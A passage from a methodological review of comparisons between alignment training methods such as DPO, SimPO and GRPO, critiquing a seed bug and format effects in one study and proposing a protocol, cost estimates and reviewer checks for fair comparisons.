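| 0.5B | 19.6 | 34.5 | 49.6 |
| 1.5B | 31.2 | 58.0 | 73.2 |
| 3B | 10.7 | 18.4 | 86.7 |
| 7B | 75.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 |

At every size, the developer's score for the untrained model is higher than Li's best score after training. Different prompts and scoring probably explain most of this. Li's comparison may therefore have mainly measured how quickly each method teaches a model to answer in one test's format. Li partly agrees, naming format compliance as the main cause of the reversal at 7B.

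### Seeds that changed nothing

After the main experiments, Li discovered that repeating a supervised run (SFT or an offline preference method) with a new seed produced exactly the same model. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored 51.18% with all three seeds. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training data, uses seed 0 by default, and oxRL never passed it the run's own seed. Li reported the fault, corrected it and repeated five methods at 1.5B.

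| Method at 1.5B | Original score (%) | Three new seeds (%) | New mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The methods kept their order, so the 1.5B ranking is sound for these settings. But the original DPO and SimPO scores were each higher than all three new scores for the same method.

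The 3B results are less reliable. DPO has two runs, at 16.45% and 12.43%, and the other methods have one each. Li gives DPO's standard deviation as 2.01 points, but the usual estimate from a sample of two is 2.84. The seed-42 scores for DPO and SimPO match the original faulty scores to two decimals, whereas at 1.5B every method's seed-42 score changed. The matching scores may come from the old runs, in which case SimPO has no corrected run at 3B.

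At 7B, where the reversal appears, Li did not independently repeat any runs. The main results report a spread of ±0.0 over two seeds for SFT, DPO and SimPO, which means that one run of each was counted twice. The sampler can't fully explain this, because LoRA initializes matrix A randomly and a new seed should have changed its values. Those initial values must also have been fixed, so anyone repeating the experiment needs to check both the sampler and the initialization.

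Under strict scoring, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B. The choice of test questions alone gives that difference a standard error of about 1.4 points if we ignore the pairing of questions, and variation between training runs would add to it. So Li's advice to prefer SimPO at 7B and above relies on a gap that could easily be due to chance. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT is too large to attribute to chance, though it depends on strict scoring.

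Other studies of models this size don't find a consistent winner between SimPO and DPO. Meng and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K after training them on chat data. SimPO led DPO by less than a point for two models and trailed by 5 and 7 points for the others. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports nearly equal GSM8K scores for the two methods with Mistral 7B, at 37.7% and 37.6%. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used LoRA and five seeds, and measured how often 8-billion-parameter models ranked preference pairs correctly. SimPO led by 3.2 points for one model and 0.2 for another.

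### What five seeds could detect

Li states that five runs of each DPO variant at 1.5B give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 percentage point. DPO's standard deviation over its five runs was 2.27 points. Putting that into the formula from the previous section gives

2.8 × 2.27 × √(2/5) ≈ 4.0 points

or 5.5 points after the Bonferroni correction. If a variant were truly one point better than DPO, the experiment had about an 11% chance of detecting it without the correction and a 1% chance with it. Reliable detection would take about 80 seeds per method even without the correction. Li's figure would be nearly right for a standard deviation of 0.61, the value Li reports for DPO's three corrected runs, but the variant results show a much larger spread.

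Eleven of the 19 variants had higher averages than DPO. Li argues that tuning each variant is unlikely to change the conclusion, but ORPO was already about four points ahead of DPO without tuning.

The reported spreads don't fit the seed fault either. According to Li, 12 of the 20 methods ended with exactly the same loss on all five seeds because of the sampler. Identical training should produce identical models, and Li's test always picks the most probable token, so those 12 methods should show no variation in accuracy. But accuracy varies for every method in the variant results, with spreads from 0.60 points for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO. If the faulty sampler had been in use, DPO should also have scored 51.18% every time, but it averaged 49.76%. Perhaps the accuracies come from corrected runs and the losses from earlier ones. The p-values depend on these spreads, so they are hard to trust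 until someone matches the scores to the training logs.

Li's practical advice to use plain DPO has some outside support. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary tests in which IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. But Li's variant experiments don't justify extending the advice to larger models, because they used only the 1.5B model, and Li's own first conclusion is that rankings at small sizes don't predict those at 7B.

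### How large each effect is

Li's estimate of about 50 points for model size matches the gap between the best trained models at 0.5B and 7B, which score 34.5% and 85.8%. Before alignment training, the models already differed by 56 points in Li's scoring and by 42 in the developer's. Size clearly matters more than method on this test, but nearly all of its effect predates that training.

The 9-point effect of online training is SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5B. SGRPO led SFT, which is also offline, by only 3.6 points. The 1-point effect of the loss function seems to come from DPO, IPO and KTO at 1.5B, which originally finished within 1.2 points of one another. After the seed correction, their range was 3.2 points, and including SimPO makes it 13.6.

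Li also found that the methods hardly differed outside the training task. Five methods whose scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K were within 0.54 points of each other on MATH, a harder test with 5,000 problems. Each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The narrow range fits the view that training mostly taught format, though longer or better-tuned training might have produced larger differences.

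| Claim | What supports it | The run that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings reverse between 3B and 7B | The order reverses among LoRA runs under strict scoring, with one distinct run per method at 7B | SFT, DPO and SimPO at both sizes, with LoRA and full fine-tuning, tuned separately, with five working seeds and one test prompt |
| SimPO is best at 7B | A 2.0-point strict lead over DPO; fourth place under flexible scoring | The 7B runs above, scored with both extractors |
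| SimPO is worst at small sizes | A large, repeated deficit at 1.5B, with β = 0.1 | SimPO at 1.5B with β between 1 and 20 |
| No variant beats DPO | Five runs each at 1.5B, able to detect gaps of about 4 points or more | Tuned ORPO and DPO with ten new seeds each, enough to detect about 2.8 points |
| Online training beats SFT at 1.5B | A 3.6-point lead over three seeds, with 12 times the GPU-hours | SFT with a tuned learning rate and the same GPU-hours as SGRPO |
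| Model size matters most | Large gaps between untrained models, in Li's scores and the developer's | All four models before and after training, tested with the developer's prompt |
| Methods differ little outside the trained task | A range of 0.54 points on MATH at 1.5B | The same test after tuned training, with several seeds per method |

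## A standard for running and reporting a fair comparison

Li made about 240 runs, but none was an independent repeat at 7 billion parameters, the model size on which the study's main claim depends. Li could have fit those repeats into the same budget by deciding beforehand which claim mattered most. The protocol below requires such decisions before the first run. Its minimum version supports a narrow claim, and its fuller version supports a broader one.

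| Step | Minimum | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Name the one factor that varies, and say whether the methods run at identical settings, at their own best settings or at equal cost | List everything else that differs between the arms, with a control run for each item |
| 2. Primary test | Before the final runs, write down the benchmark, scoring program, margin and statistical test | Publish the plan before training, with predictions and a rule for excluding runs |
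| 3. Parameterization | Train both methods with LoRA or both with full fine-tuning, and limit the claim to that choice | Run all four combinations and report the interaction |
| 4. Budget | Hold one budget equal and report a second, such as GPU-hours | Score the methods at several budgets, and give the cheaper one the spare compute |
| 5. Search | Give each combination the same number of trials over equally wide ranges, choose on validation data and publish every trial | Extend any range whose edge wins, use several seeds per setting and plot the expected best score against trials |
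| 6. Baselines | Prompt the starting model properly and reproduce the rival's published score | Add SFT on the chosen responses and best-of-n sampling |
| 7. Final seeds | Train five new seeds per combination and check that the models differ | Calculate the number of seeds from the margin and the expected spread |
| 8. Report | Give learning curves, every seed's score and an interval for the difference | Add a second scoring program and release the saved outputs |

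### Where the steps go wrong

Varying a single factor is difficult when methods differ in several ways at once. PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its reward model and its use of responses generated during training. A researcher interested only in the effect of these responses can compare DPO with online DPO, which keeps the same loss. Researchers who compare DPO with PPO directly are testing all three differences together and should say so.

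The factor under test also has to be active during training. In AlgoPerf, a public benchmark for optimizers such as Adam, one submission used AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to Adam's. The submission phased this average in over 500,000 steps, but AlgoPerf's tasks last between about 8,000 and 113,000. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled et al., 2026) found that the submission was effectively AdamW, a standard version of Adam. It came second out of 13, while a submission that did use the slower average came twelfth. In alignment training, logging the KL penalty, the share of tokens that PPO clips and the number of trained weights would reveal most faults of this kind.

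For the second step, Alderete and colleagues froze each analysis plan by recording its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so that any edit would change the code. They had predicted that LoRA would fall further behind when the model had to write a reason after its verdict, but the gap closed. The frozen plan shows that they came up with their explanation after seeing the result. Outsiders will be convinced by a hash only if the researcher posts it somewhere public and dated before the runs start.

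Two methods with the same budget can get different amounts of experience, depending on the unit used to count it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two agents learning a maze. One explores for 9,999 steps in its first attempt, and the other finds the goal in 100. The first agent seems to learn much faster if the budget is counted in attempts, but the two may hardly differ if it is counted in steps. A language model's response corresponds to one attempt, so when two methods are given the same number of responses, the one whose model writes longer responses gets more training text.

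Choosing settings on the test set can raise scores without any real improvement. Alderete and colleagues first tuned LoRA's learning rate this way and found gains of 1.04 to 1.34 points. They estimated that this selection alone could produce 1.03 points, so they moved the search to validation data.

Five final seeds are a minimum, and they are enough to detect only fairly large differences. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an earlier test in which researchers ran one algorithm with ten seeds and averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves seemed to come from different algorithms. Alderete and colleagues also assigned runs to machines by seed rather than by method, so that an unusual machine could not give one method an advantage.

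### A table to fill in

The form below has one column for each arm of the comparison. It is filled in with invented entries for DPO and GRPO, both used to train LoRA adapters on a model with 7 billion weights.

| Item | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model's score, properly prompted (%) | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Trained weights | LoRA on all matrices, rank 32, α = 32 | Same |
| Training data | 60,000 preference pairs | 60,000 prompts, four rollouts each; reward model from the same pairs |
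| Budget held equal | 60,000 preference labels | 60,000 preference labels |
| Operations per run, including any reward model | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | 10.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPU-hours per run | 3 | 18 |
| Learning rates searched | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Values of β searched | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0005 to 0.05 |
| Trials, and how many failed | 12, of which 1 | 12, of which 3 |
| Best value at the edge of a range? | No | No |
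| GPU-hours for search, final runs and pilots | 36, 15, 10 | 216, 90, 40 |
| Method's published score, and the score reproduced (%) | 57.0, 56.6 | 64.2, 63.9 |
| Final score for each seed (%) | 68.9, 70.2, 69.5, 70.8, 69.1 | 71.0, 72.6, 70.7, 71.9, 72.3 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 69.7, 0.8 | 71.7, 0.8 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 310 | 355 |
| Answers the scorer could not read (%) | 0.9 | 0.4 |

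GRPO leads by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 3.2. If the plan had set a margin of 2 points, the paper could report that GRPO is ahead but not that its lead is large enough to matter. The result also wouldn't justify recommending GRPO to someone with a fixed compute budget, because each GRPO run took six times as many GPU-hours.

### Warning signs for reviewers

- LoRA and full fine-tuning share a learning rate, as in Yin and colleagues' experiments.
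- The best setting lies at the end of the range, as most of the best learning rates did in Spangher and colleagues' ranking.
- The paper gives the new method's search but only a copied score or default settings for its rival.
- Different seeds or different configurations have identical scores, which is how Li found the fault in oxRL.
- The starting model scores well below its developer's figure, as in most of the papers that Chandak and colleagues checked.
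- Most of the gain disappears under a second answer extractor, as it did in Lyu's tests.
- The paper calls two methods equal because it found no significant difference between them.
- The runs use one model size or one parameterization, and the abstract mentions neither.

Some faults don't show in the scores. Alderete and colleagues list several that they met, or narrowly avoided, in their pilot runs. The adapter software gave an error only if none of the requested layer names matched, so a misspelled name could leave part of the model without an adapter. Two pieces of code each added a start-of-text marker. In the dataset they used, 219 of the 1,964 test rows had prompts that also appeared in the training data, and 34 of those carried a different label there. Their software now blocks or corrects these faults. Reviewers can ask for the number of trained weights, the names of the adapted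 matrices and a count of test prompts that appear in the training data.

### What a full comparison costs

Suppose a researcher compares DPO with a reinforcement learning method, each with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Each of the four combinations gets 12 search trials and 5 final seeds, which makes 68 runs. If a DPO run takes 3 GPU-hours and a reinforcement learning run takes 18, the costs are:

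| GPU-hours | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 24 runs per method | 72 | 432 | 504 |
| Final seeds, 10 runs per method | 30 | 180 | 210 |
| **Total** | **102** | **612** | **714** |

At the $3 per GPU-hour that Li paid, this costs about $2,140. With a standard deviation of 1 pp between runs, the design can reliably detect a 1.8 pp difference between the methods under either parameterization, and a 2.5 pp interaction.

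Search takes 71% of the total, so most of the possible savings are there. Each row below makes one change to the full design.

| Change | GPU-hours | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | – |
| Make search runs a third as long | 378 | Each method had its best settings for a full-length run |
| Search on a model an eighth of the size | 273 | Each method had its best settings at this size |
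| Stop 9 of the 12 trials after a quarter of the run | 431 | One method can reach a higher final score |
| Train three final seeds instead of five | 630 | Any difference smaller than about 2.3 pp |
| Use LoRA only | 357 | Anything about full fine-tuning |

Shortening the search runs is usually the best of these cuts. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run*, part of a guide to tuning, suggests running many short experiments and saving the longest runs for the final candidates. This is risky because the best settings depend on the length of training. The ratio of LoRA's best learning rate to that of full fine-tuning is higher in very short runs, so a very short search could lead to a rate that is too high for LoRA's final runs. The ranking of methods can also change. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a comparison in which the Muon optimizer did best in short runs but two others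 overtook it in longer ones. Rerunning the best two settings of each combination at full length would add 84 GPU-hours and catch many of these errors.

Carrying settings over from a smaller model saves more but is riskier. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, Kasimbeg and colleagues tried 100 settings of each of four optimizers on nine tasks. Muon had the highest average speed score when each task could use its own best setting. When all nine had to share one setting, Muon kept only 47% of its score, while NAdamW, a variant of Adam, kept 66% and ranked first. Those tasks range from translation to reconstructing medical scans, so the best settings should differ less between two sizes of one language model. But DPO's best β for chat differed threefold between the two Llama models that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned. A study of whether rankings change with model size should not carry settings over,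 because settings that suit only one size could themselves reverse the ranking.

Stopping weak trials early favours settings that learn quickly. An early check would probably have eliminated Khatri and colleagues' larger batch size, which started slowly but finished higher. Stopped trials also lack the final scores needed to calculate the expected best score for each number of trials.

Dropping two seeds saves only 84 GPU-hours and affects every conclusion, so it should be one of the last cuts. Dropping a parameterization halves the compute and doesn't harm the remaining comparison, provided the paper limits its claim to the parameterization it tested.

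A researcher can also save compute by searching unequally at first. Reinforcement learning could start with four trials per combination instead of 12, which saves 288 GPU-hours. If it still beats a fully tuned DPO, the researcher can stop, because more tuning should only increase its lead. If it loses, the researcher needs to run the other eight trials before concluding that DPO is better. The plan should state this rule in advance.

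### What existing standards require

AlgoPerf, a contest for training algorithms, has unusually detailed rules for tuning. It fixes the models, losses and hardware, and measures how long each submission takes to reach a target score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the contest. In the first, each submission includes either a single search space for all tasks or a list of five settings. The organizers try five settings, take the fastest run that reaches the target, repeat the process five times with new seeds and use the median time. In the second, submissions must tune themselves, and the time they spend searching counts towards their result. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced these rules, allowed self-tuning submissions three times as long as the others.

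On one image task, several submissions reached the target in at least one of the five repeats but failed in most of them, so a single lucky repeat would have misrepresented them. But scoring a submission in the first version took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or nearly 28,000 GPU-hours. The organizers proposed using three repeats instead of five, which would cut the compute by 40%. They also found that scoring on a smaller set of tasks could change the rankings substantially.

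AlgoPerf can't settle the disputes in alignment training. Submissions aren't allowed to change the loss, which is what separates SFT from DPO. None of the nine tasks involves preferences or rewards, so there are no rules for counting the labels, reward models or rollouts a method uses. The time a method takes to reach a target also doesn't show how far the model drifted on the way, or whether a judge model gave longer answers higher scores.

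Patterson and colleagues recommend a two-stage experiment. The researcher first runs every setting several times, extending the range if the best value is at its edge, then runs the chosen settings again and compares them. Repeating every setting is stricter than the minimum above, which allows one run per trial. Three runs per setting would increase the search in the worked design from 504 to 1,512 GPU-hours. One run per setting is a reasonable compromise for language models because the final seeds remove the advantage of a lucky trial, though the setting chosen may be slightly worse than the best one. Patterson and colleagues wrote for agents that learn in simulated environments, so their method needs additional rules for adapters, reward models and the KL divergence from a reference model.

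The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) requires every submission to include a checklist on which authors state whether they explained how they chose their hyperparameters, what variation their error bars capture and how much compute each run used. NeurIPS also asks them to estimate total compute and to say whether the project used more than the reported experiments did, for example in failed runs. Few of the papers in earlier sections report that additional compute.

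Authors can answer every question on the NeurIPS checklist well and still treat one of their methods unfairly, because its questions are about disclosure. For example, they could report 50 tuning trials for the new method and none for its rival. The checklist doesn't require equal tuning, matched compute or a baseline that reproduces its published score. Authors may also answer "no" if they justify it, and NeurIPS accepts reasons such as error bars taking too much compute.

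An older list, the *Reproducibility Checklist* from NAACL, a 2021 conference on language processing, is more specific about hyperparameter search. It calls for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in the search and the validation score corresponding to each test score. According to ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences in the same field, this kind of checklist grew out of Dodge and colleagues' work on reporting. Adding the number of trials per method to the NeurIPS checklist would expose many of the unequal searches in this literature.

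### Small budgets, new methods and whole recipes

Strict standards can shut out small groups, and $2,140 is a lot of money for a student, but testing a narrower claim costs much less. A LoRA-only comparison with five final seeds, and with search runs cut to a third of the full length, would take 189 GPU-hours, less than the roughly 235 that Li used. Alderete and colleagues' project took 109 GPU-hours on rented consumer GPUs and cost $88.60, including pilots and follow-up runs. It used 15 seeds for most of its trained combinations, though its models had only 400 million weights. If teams published their search trials, small groups could start from those instead of repeating the search.

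Nobody is likely to do five repeats of a run as large as Khatri and colleagues', which took 100,000 GPU-hours. Researchers can instead measure the variation between seeds on a smaller model, as Khatri and colleagues partly did with three repeated runs, and avoid drawing conclusions from gaps no larger than that variation. A single large run can still show that something is possible, but it's weak evidence that one method is a point better than another.

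A protocol designed around existing methods can also put new ones at a disadvantage, as happened in the AlgoPerf benchmark. Schedule-Free AdamW trains at one set of weights but is scored at a running average of them. Some image models also store statistics about their inputs. The submission collected these at the training weights, so they didn't match the averaged weights, and accuracy stalled on one task. The organizers changed the benchmark's software to give submissions more control over these statistics. A corrected version took first place overall and trained stably on that task, although it still missed the target there. The organizers also added a language model task, newer GPUs and a shorter time limit for self-tuning submissions, now 1.5 times the standard one. If a standard has version numbers, it can change in this way and readers can still interpret old results.

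The steps above fix how researchers compare alignment training methods but leave them free to change the loss, the data or the model. If a new method has a setting that no earlier method had, researchers add that setting to the new method's search. A fixed benchmark is the greater danger, because it would reward methods for suiting its tasks. Having researchers choose and name one primary test for each paper in advance avoids this.

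The remaining objection is that users choose whole recipes, including data, code and default settings, so isolating the loss may answer a question that few of them have. Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025) accept much of this. They point out that experiments can measure only particular implementations, not the abstract idea behind them, so AlgoPerf scores complete submissions. Patterson and colleagues also see value in demonstrations of whole systems, but warn against treating them as scientific studies.

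Comparing whole recipes is fair if the conclusion is about recipes, but misleading if the paper credits one ingredient. Two submissions to AlgoPerf used Muon, one scoring 0.28 and the other 0.42. Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time to find out why. A different software framework raised the score by 0.012, dividing the work among GPUs raised it by 0.017, and new hyperparameters raised it by 0.109, nearly four fifths of the gap. Comparing the two recipes as wholes is enough to choose the better submission, but anyone trying to improve the weaker one would need the step-by-step comparison to learn that most of its deficit came from its hyperparameters.
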